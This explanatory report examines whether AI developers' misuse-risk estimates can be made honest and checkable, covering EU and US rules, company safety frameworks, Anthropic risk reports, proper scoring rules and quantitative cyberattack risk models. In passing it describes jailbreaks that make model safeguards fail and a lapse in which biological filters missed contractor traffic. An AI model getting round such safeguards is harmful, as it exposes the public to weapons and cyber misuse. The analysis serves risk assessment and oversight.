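# Can developers' estimates of AI misuse risk be made honest and checkable?

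## What are AI developers asked to estimate, and what do they report?

AI misuse risk assessment means judging how likely people are to cause serious harm with an AI system and how bad that harm would be. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy for such risks in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own, and since 2025 governments have required parts of such assessment by law.

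Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. It excludes accidents and cases in which a system acts against the wishes of everyone involved. In a September 2026 threat-intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse it had disrupted since the previous December in seven areas, including scams, influence operations, cyberattacks and biology. Laws and company policies concentrate on attacks that could kill dozens to millions of people or cost billions of dollars, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons or through computer networks.

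European law defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A misuse probability is the chance that a specified kind of misuse causes a specified level of harm in a specified period, and it means little without all three. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives an estimate close to this form. If AI systems raised the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase with 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by 0.0085).

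The 0.15% in that example is the baseline, the level of harm to expect without the AI system. Uplift is the increase over the baseline in a would-be attacker's chance of success, speed or scale. Anthropic measured a narrow form of uplift in a trial reported in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and those with Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Every participant made critical errors. Safeguards are measures that stop or hinder misuse, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its users or limiting who has access.

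The choice of baseline can change a risk estimate a great deal. Anthropic distinguishes "marginal" risk, which is what its models add to the risk from other developers' systems, from "absolute" risk, which is what would exist if every developer had models and practices like its own. If ten companies each sell a model that gives an attacker the same help, each can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero even when the absolute risk is high.

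### The European code

The European Union imposes the most detailed duties. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of a Code of Practice, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must comply in another way. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations. Every signatory must analyse four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

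The company first writes scenarios for how each risk could come about. It tests its AI model and collects evidence that does not depend on that model, such as incident data, forecasts and the views of expert panels. It then models the risk. A full risk model explicitly describes the steps from the AI model's abilities to harm and attaches a number to each one. The Code calls only for "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" that build on the scenarios, and does not specify whether the steps must be quantified.

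Next, Measure 3.4 of the Code requires signatories to "estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk." The measure weakens this requirement considerably by allowing estimates to be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The Code's examples include a single score such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a grid that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A company that writes "moderate" has met this requirement, although the word could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. The measure also requires state-of-the-art estimation methods, so a regulator might one day argue that words no longer suffice, but the list of examples would make that argument hard to win.

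The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it sets its own "systemic risk tiers". These must be measurable, include at least one tier that the model has not reached, and be "defined in terms of model capabilities". Including risk estimates is optional. A release decision can therefore depend mainly on what a model can do, and less on how likely harm is. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed until it has added safeguards or restricted the model and repeated the assessment.

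One clause in this part requires the company to apply a safety margin that allows for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The company can judge that accuracy only if it has kept its old assessments in a form it can compare with what later happened.

The Code also asks each company to forecast, for each risk with tiers, when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and the company must justify it and state the assumptions and uncertainties. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can later check these forecasts against what happened, since companies must send it their frameworks unredacted within five business days of confirming them. But the forecasts are about when a capability will arrive, so a company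 could get every date right and still be badly wrong about how often anyone does harm.

The Act as adopted in 2024 allowed the Commission to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026. The Commission can also, through the AI Office, demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company for supplying incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request.

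### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for the other American state laws. It covers "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a hacker directs the model at every step therefore appears to fall outside the definition. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same casualty and damage thresholds, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal published in June, recommends a definition in line with California's.

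Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is the closest these laws come to a rule about honest estimates, though it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it will require published frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to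 require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

At the federal level, there are so far only voluntary commitments and proposed legislation. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer (2026) counted three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

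None of the European or state rules requires a numerical probability of harm, and the published accounts of the accord and the bills mention no such requirement. The state laws set a numerical threshold for severity, at more than 50 victims, but describe likelihood only as "foreseeable and material".

### What the companies publish

Company policies are also based on capability. Each describes a level of help that a model might give a certain kind of attacker, and ties stronger safeguards to that level. The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026).

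| | Weapons: attackers with modest means | Weapons: expert attackers | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level | Yes |
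| Anthropic | Significant help to people with a basic technical background in making and deploying weapons with catastrophic potential | Significant help to, for example, expert-backed teams, with potential damage far beyond COVID-19 | No |

The entries in the first column look similar across companies, but the companies use different standards. OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that doesn't change as other AI models improve. It also defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an attack that killed 60 people could count as a catastrophe in California but fall far below OpenAI's threshold. Google DeepMind refers to expected harm, meaning the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm per success. Calculating this requires probabilities,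 but the framework gives none. Anthropic's thresholds leave out cyberattacks, although the European code makes cyber offence one of its four compulsory risks.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has gone further than a threshold by committing the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months with an overall judgement for each threat. On the policy's web page, Anthropic says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February judgements were in words. Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It applied each rating to both marginal and absolute risk.

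Anthropic justified these two ratings differently. For known weapons, it conceded that its strongest models might already have crossed the capability threshold. It based the low rating on safeguards: filters that block dangerous answers, vetting of users exempt from the filters, and payments to outsiders who find ways around them. That rating would no longer hold if the filters failed. For novel weapons, Anthropic had not yet aimed its filters at every relevant use and relied on its models' limited abilities, so a more capable model would undermine that rating.

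By August both grounds had changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that month disclosed that the biological filters had not covered the traffic of contractors on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). On novel weapons, The Next Web reports, Anthropic now accepted that its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers. In May, it had changed the threshold from whether a model could "significantly help" such attackers to whether it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said the change was meant to track the threat more closely, and it may well do so. But a model that may give significant uplift would have been hard to place below the old threshold, and it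 falls below the new one. The policy went through five versions between February and July, the last being version 3.4, so it is difficult to follow a single threshold over time.

The February report does contain numbers, but mostly for intermediate steps. One concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model's safeguards fail. An earlier Anthropic analysis had forecast that publicly known, highly effective jailbreaks that work across many questions would be available on one day in five to ten, "or less". By February the company knew of none in more than six months. The forecast was correct, but because it included the words "or less", only a higher frequency could have proved it wrong. In a footnote, Anthropic also mentioned that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages when it decides which threats to study, but it did not publish them. The evaluation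 group METR (2026) reviewed a different section, on automated research, and concluded that the section did not adequately support its rating.

In August, Anthropic published a numerical probability of a catastrophe involving a novel weapon with effects far worse than COVID-19, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). The company put the chance that a given well-resourced actor tries to build such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape at 5% to 20% per decade. The overall estimate runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

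Multiplying the three low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each actor, and multiplying the three high ones gives 1 in 500. Ten such actors would produce exactly the published range, although Mowshowitz gives no count and asks how many are meant. He also thinks several of the inputs are too low, arguing that large states have often tried to build such weapons and that accidental releases have happened before.

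The top of the range is 400 times the bottom. More important for misuse, the range covers the chance of the catastrophe from all causes, and Mowshowitz's account contains no separate figure for how much of that chance comes from AI, let alone from Claude. Without that split, there is no baseline for judging how much releasing a model adds to the danger.

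## When is a probability honest, and when can it be checked?

An estimate is honest if it reports what the estimator believes. Anthropic's range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade may well be honest, but that would not make it accurate or help an outsider find a mistake in it. An estimator is calibrated if events it gives an x per cent probability happen about x per cent of the time. An estimate is checkable if an outsider can test it in a way that a wrong estimate would probably fail. It is contestable if someone can bring a formal challenge that can force a revision.

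### One property without another

The clearest examples come from weather forecasting, because forecasters have published probabilities for decades and soon learn whether it rained. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) uses "consistency" for the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, and "quality" for the match between a forecast and what happens.

A forecaster can be honest but badly calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters put the chance at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Nothing suggests that they were misreporting their beliefs, so they were probably just overconfident.

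The Weather Channel's forecasts were checkable, but they may not have been honest. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared the company's forecasts for 42 American locations over 14 months with rainfall records. The company forecast a 20% chance of rain that same day on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on 5.5% of them. If 20% had been right, there was a 99% chance that the observed figure would fall between about 18.5% and 21.5%.

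Curry (2012), in *the weatherman is not a moron*, reproduced an article by the statistician Nate Silver that treated this bias as intentional, on the grounds that viewers forgive a forecast of rain on a day that stays dry but get angry when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bickel and Kim, who had worked with one of the company's meteorologists, suggested that the bias came from the way the forecasts were produced. Forecasters edited verbal descriptions such as "partly cloudy", and software then adjusted the probabilities, apparently treating everything below 30% as much the same. The rainfall records show that the forecasts were wrong, but not which explanation is right.

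A forecaster can also be calibrated without being honest. In an example from *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024), each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the previous day's. An honest forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A vague forecaster can mix wet and dry days and announce only 60% or 40%. Over ten days both have perfect records: it rains on four of the five days when the honest forecaster says 80%, and on three of the five when the vague one says 60%. Jain and Perchet prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can pass a long-run calibration test with any forecasts that are less precise than the honest ones and have the right average.

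An AI developer could do the same with its models. If it privately estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000 for each of nine models and 91 in 10,000 for a tenth, it could report 1 in 1,000 for all ten. It would remain calibrated while hiding the tenth model's much higher risk.

Calibration does not require knowledge of the subject. A forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain is calibrated. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can become calibrated on any sequence of events.

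Bickel and Kim could test the Weather Channel's forecasts and publish the results, but the forecasts were not contestable because they had no procedure for making the company respond. The AI Office can investigate a rating of "moderate" under the European code and act against the developer, but no number of attacks, or of years without one, would prove the rating wrong.

### What a testable claim has to state

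The claim "the risk is low" has the same defect. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly consider "meaningful uplift", a phrase common in safety thresholds, too vague to enforce consistently. They want risk models to produce the probability that a system exceeds a specific harm threshold within a set time.

A claim about misuse needs some further details. With invented numbers, a developer might replace "the risk is low" with this:

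> The probability is 1 in 1,000 that in 2027 someone carries out a biological attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, having used any model we have released to prepare it. This figure includes the chance that our safeguards fail or that the attacker gets round them, as well as attacks that would have succeeded without our models. If we leave those attacks out, our models add 4 in 10,000 to the baseline.

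Each detail of the claim affects the probability. Raising the threshold from 50 victims to thousands, the level used in OpenAI's framework, would lower the probability without making anyone safer. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per year is about 1 in 100 over a decade. If the claim covered only the newest model, it would exclude attacks that used last year's model.

The sentence about safeguards closes a loophole. Without it, the developer could have given a probability that applied only while its safeguards were working. If an attacker had then exploited a gap like the one at Anthropic, whose biological filters missed its contractors' traffic for eleven months, the developer could have replied that the condition was not met, so the estimate was never tested. A developer can avoid this problem by including the chance of safeguard failure in its estimate or by publishing that chance separately.

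The last two sentences of the claim separate total risk from uplift. An attacker who consulted a model but would have succeeded anyway counts toward the total but not the uplift. Only the total can be observed directly, because nobody can observe the same year without the model. Even measuring the total requires investigators to find out what the attacker used, and Jackson and colleagues note that incident records often lack this detail. Uplift has to be estimated from indirect evidence, such as trials that compare people with and without access to a model.

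The claim also gives a single number. If it said "or less", as Anthropic's jailbreak forecast does, a developer that believed the probability was 1 in a million could make the same claim.

### How scoring rules reward honesty

Once a claim has a number and a clear outcome, an outsider can score it. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and he worried that forecasters would adjust their forecasts to suit whatever system their employers used to grade them. He proposed a score that would give them no reason to. In its modern form for a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is

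(r − y)²

where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is p but reports r. The forecaster expects a loss of (1 − r)² with probability p, and a loss of r² with probability 1 − p. The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The report does not affect the term p(1 − p). The other term, (r − p)², is zero when the forecaster reports p and positive for any other report. An honest report therefore gives the forecaster the lowest expected loss, and a false one raises that loss by the square of its distance from the forecaster's true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if reporting one's true belief is the only way to get the lowest expected loss.

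Some natural-looking scores lack this property. If the loss is the absolute difference between r and y, the expected loss is p + r(1 − 2p), which is lowest at r = 0 whenever p is below one half. An AI developer who thought catastrophic misuse less likely than not would then get the best expected score by reporting that it was impossible.

The Brier score also penalizes the vague forecaster in Jain and Perchet's example. Over the ten days, the honest forecasts have an average loss of 0.16 and the vague ones 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated.

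But the penalty almost disappears for rare events. A developer that believes the risk is 1 in 100 and reports 1 in 1,000 adds only 0.000081 to its expected Brier loss, where the worst possible loss is 1. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, penalizes this understatement more heavily. Its loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table gives the loss under each rule if the attack happens.

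| Reported probability | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999998 | 13.8 |
| Zero | 1 | Infinite |

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic rule when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, as it clearly does for misuse. Even so, the developer in the example adds only about 0.014 to its expected logarithmic loss by understating the risk tenfold. That increase will change its behaviour only if the stake attached to it exceeds what the company gains from looking safe.

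*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out that proper scoring rules encourage forecasters to report their best judgement, which may still be wrong.

A fair scheme has to score forecasts in years without an attack too, though regulators would be tempted to look at these scores only after a disaster. If a forecaster's score counts only when the attack happens, the only loss that matters is (1 − r)², and the best report is 100%, whatever the forecaster believes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes this problem for extreme events in general. When the public judges forecasts only by the extreme cases, even the most skilful forecasters look bad, and they can look better by exaggerating.

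*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) casts doubt on whether proper scoring rules are adequate for judging how well a forecast describes the most extreme outcomes. A forecast of attack severity can get almost the best possible average score and still be badly wrong about how large the worst attacks might be.

It also takes a lot of data to tell rival forecasts of rare events apart by their scores. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examined events with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, using between 2,000 and 20,000 observations. It recommends working out in advance whether the expected data could distinguish the forecasts. For catastrophic misuse, the data probably could not.

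### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose an event has probability π in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − π)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when π is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If π were higher than 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no events in n trials. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as an upper limit with 95% confidence when the event has not happened in n trials.

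*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can be 95% confident that its risk is at most about 3%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that did not appear in trials.

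For AI misuse, a natural trial is one developer's models in use for one year (a developer-year). Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 per developer-year would take about 3,000 developer-years without an attack, since 3/n must fall to 1/1,000. The European code's drafters expected it to cover at most about 15 companies, which would need 200 years to accumulate that record.

Refuting the claim takes much less time. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one attack within 50 developer-years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. Fifteen companies accumulate 50 developer-years in a little over three years. By the usual statistical standard, one attack in that time would refute the claim, provided that someone had fixed the 50-developer-year window before the attack.

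| True probability per developer-year | Chance of an attack within 50 developer-years | Quiet developer-years needed to support the figure | Calendar years, with 15 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 92% | 60 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 300 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 30,000 | 2,000 |

The second column also shows how little a period without attacks proves. Fifty developer-years without an attack would be good evidence against a risk of 1 in 20. But such a run has a 95% chance if the risk is 1 in 1,000 and a 61% chance if it is 1 in 100, so it does little to distinguish the two. A developer that understates its risk tenfold will usually go years without an attack.

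Anthropic's published range has the same weakness. If the catastrophe it describes happened within the decade, the estimate would look badly wrong, because even the top of the range gave it only a 1 in 50 chance. If the decade passed without it, that would barely help in choosing between 1 in 50 and 1 in 20,000, because every figure in the range gave that outcome at least a 98% chance.

Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered standards such as the one for civil airliners, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports their conclusion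 that nobody can confirm dependability at such levels for systems that rely on software.

A reasonable objection to relying on 3/n is that it ignores other evidence, such as how hard it is to make a pathogen and how seldom anyone has tried. After 50 developer-years without an incident, it gives an upper limit of 6% a year, which few people who know these things would take as their actual estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". It argues that a statistician should build such information into the estimate from the start, because a deliberately cautious bound can mislead when it enters later calculations.

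This is good advice for making an estimate but less helpful for checking one, because with so little data the starting belief determines the answer. Suppose a developer starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one attack in 1,000 developer-years, and a critic starts with the equivalent of one in 100. Both then use the standard method to add the same 50 developer-years without an attack. The developer's estimate becomes 1 in 1,050 and the critic's becomes 1 in 150. The estimates started a factor of ten apart and are still a factor of seven apart, so the disagreement is about the starting beliefs, and the record of attacks cannot resolve it.

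### When the trials are not alike

These calculations assume that every developer-year carries the same risk, but developers release new models and change their safeguards every few months, and Jackson and colleagues note that methods of attack and defence also change from month to month. A record without attacks therefore limits only the average risk over the whole period, and the current risk may be far higher. Suppose that 40 developer-years carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, and that the latest ten, with more capable models, carried 1 in 100 each. The chance of no attack in all 50 would still be about 90%. A developer could cite that record to support an estimate of 1 in 1,000 when the current risk was ten times as high.

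A claim about one particular model with one particular set of safeguards is even harder to check. If the developer replaces the model after six months, there is only half a developer-year of evidence to check the claim against.

The trials are not independent either. A new way around safeguards may work on several companies' models at once, so 15 developers in one year may amount to far fewer than 15 separate trials. Attackers also choose between models, so one company's clean record may mean only that another company's model was easier to misuse.

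Scoring works better than the 3/n rule when conditions change, because each forecast applies to its own period and models. Waghmare and Ziegel cite work that justifies comparing forecasters by their average scores even under changing conditions. A developer could therefore build a record across many generations of models, as long as it forecast fairly frequent events, such as the discovery of a new jailbreak. If it gave each of 100 separate events a 10% chance, about 10 should happen, and anything from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable. If 25 happened, an outsider would have strong evidence that the developer's estimates were too low.

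Precursor events, which are lesser events on the way to a disaster, partly make up for the rarity of catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing separate steps of a risk model against controlled trials, for example by comparing its assumptions about novice hackers with how much an AI model actually helps them. But the last steps, from a capable attacker to mass casualties, have few countable precursors, and a developer with an excellent record of predicting jailbreaks could still be wrong about the probability of these steps by a factor of a hundred.

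## How is a misuse probability put together?

Nobody can calculate the probability of an unprecedented attack from past cases, so estimators build it from smaller quantities that are easier to judge. Anthropic did this in August 2026 when it built its estimate for novel weapons from three separate chances. Most published risk models start from expected harm, which is also a product of three factors:

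expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

In an invented example, criminals attempt one kind of cyberattack 200 times a year. The attacker has to enter a company's network, take control of its main systems, copy its data and extort a payment. The chances of completing these steps are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, each given that the attacker has completed the earlier steps. Multiplying them gives a 3% chance that an attempt succeeds, or an average of six successes a year. If each success costs $2 million, the baseline is $12 million a year.

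If AI raises the number of attempts by half and the chance of completing each step by a fifth, there are 300 attempts and the steps have chances of 0.6, 0.48, 0.36 and 0.6, so 6.2% of attempts succeed. Expected harm triples to about $37 million a year, although no input rises by more than half, because the increases multiply.

Turning expected harm into a misuse probability also requires knowing how much the harm varies between attacks. If 1 in 10,000 successful attacks did more than $1 billion of damage, the yearly chance of such an attack would be about 1 in 1,700 without AI and 1 in 540 with it. Both figures depend on the 1 in 10,000 rate, and evidence is usually scarcest for the rarest and worst attacks.

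### The six-step method

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues expand this arithmetic into a six-step method. Most of them work at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management.

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, published lists of the three give 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues keep a small set of scenarios that resemble past attacks or in which AI seems likely to matter, and they discard unrealistic pairings, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence target.

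The second step splits each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Separating attackers from attempts lets the estimate account both for new attackers AI may draw in and for existing ones it may help work faster.

The chance of success usually needs further splitting. If an attacker must complete every step, the estimator multiplies the probabilities, as in the example above. If any one of several routes will do and the attacker can try them all, the chance that at least one works is

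1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)

where each p is the chance that one route works, assuming that the routes are independent. An attacker with a 30% chance of entering a network by phishing and a 20% chance of entering through a software flaw therefore has a 44% chance of getting in. If trying one route rules out the others, the attacker has only the chance that goes with the route chosen.

Third, the estimator sets the baseline by giving every factor a value for attackers who get no significant help from AI. To choose these values, the estimator uses base rates, case histories and a review by at least one specialist.

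The fourth step is to pick indicators, which are measurements of an AI system used to estimate its effect on attackers. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks. They consider red-teaming and trials with human participants more comprehensive, but these are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested. Benchmarks are cheap enough for anyone to run on each new model.

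In the fifth step, experts link the indicator to the factors. For each factor, they consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and estimate what the factor would be if each task were the hardest that an AI model could reliably solve. They give a best guess, a range of plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Filling in the gaps between tasks produces a curve, which the estimator can use to convert a new model's benchmark score into a value for the factor.

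The last step combines the factors by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. A computer fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers, then draws one value for each factor and multiplies the values together. In the invented example, one draw might combine 260 attempts, a 4.5% chance of success and $2.4 million per success, for a total of $28 million. Another might give $43 million. The spread of totals across thousands of draws shows how uncertain the estimate is.

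Simulation also avoids an error that comes from multiplying best guesses. Experts tend to report the most likely value, but the mean is higher when the range extends further above that value than below it, so a product of best guesses comes out too small. For quantities such as the number of attempts, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with mean (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If an expert's answers imply 200, 300 and 700 attempts, the mean is 350, which is 50 more than the most likely value.

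The resulting range covers the experts' uncertainty about *average* yearly harm, but not chance variation from year to year. If a model gave a range of $20 million to $50 million and attackers did $70 million of damage the next year, the model could still be right. To test it, an outsider would need a second range that included this variation.

### Nine cyberattack models

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that could do the hardest tasks they had selected from two hacking benchmarks.

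Expected yearly damage with the AI of October 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing showed the largest proportional increase. The estimates for the hypothetical system were significantly higher still. The seven-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers a noticeable advantage.

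The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated damage fell. One reason was a judgement that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other was an artefact of the shape of the ranges. Some baseline ranges had a long upper tail, while the ranges for attackers with AI were narrower and more symmetrical, which lowered the mean even where nobody had argued that AI would reduce the damage.

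Murray and colleagues then calculated how much each factor contributed to the change. They applied Shapley values to logarithms, so when factors multiply, each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of its increase. In the invented example, attempts rise by a factor of 1.5 and each of the four steps by 1.2, so attempts account for 36% of the increase and each step for 16%. In the nine models, the number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage per success each contributed most in some scenarios and little in others, while attempts per attacker never contributed most. Among the stages of an attack, AI tended to help most with getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage, but this also varied widely.

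These results are weakly supported, because human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary specialists. When they tried both methods on the ransomware scenario, the simulated estimates were similar to the human ones for probabilities but up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. The humans' estimate of the total increase was far higher, in places more than ten times as high. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore understate the risk considerably. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

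The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that determined attackers can still get round safeguards, and they suggest multiplying the estimate by the chance of obtaining access once safeguards improve. A developer assessing its own model would need to include this factor, since its safeguards are the part of the calculation it controls and knows best.

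### The worm study

A model can also focus on one difficult step. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, does this for worms that destroy or lock up data. Worms are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. The study estimates that two such worms in 2017 did about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) of damage.

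Both relied on attack tools developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Attackers used the tools within two months of the leak. Halstead and Righetti take this as evidence that the main obstacle is developing an "elite exploit", meaning code that takes control of widely used software without any action by the victim. The leak removed that obstacle, and the remaining work went quickly.

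One risk model for computer worms uses a defined level of AI ability, at which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The model combines attackers' capability, their willingness to release a worm and the damage it would do. In this model, if AI reached that level, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

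As a check, Halstead and Righetti had cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimate the overall risk directly. Two such estimates put the increase at roughly three to five times. The median probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 about tripled. Halstead and Righetti, the median expert and the median forecaster broadly agreed on the risk's order of magnitude, but the respondents had read an earlier version of the report, so these views were not fully independent. Each survey round had only 17 to 21 respondents, and they disagreed sharply about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. Some of the agreement on the total may therefore come from differences that cancelled out.

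All these figures are conditional on AI reaching the defined level, in a model that is free to download and has no safeguards. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would already meet the definition.

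### From expected harm to a limit on access

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use the expected-harm formula to work out how tightly a developer would need to restrict a model. They divide cyberattacks into ten types and start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. For each type, they estimate how many attempts AI would add, how many of those would succeed and what each success would cost.

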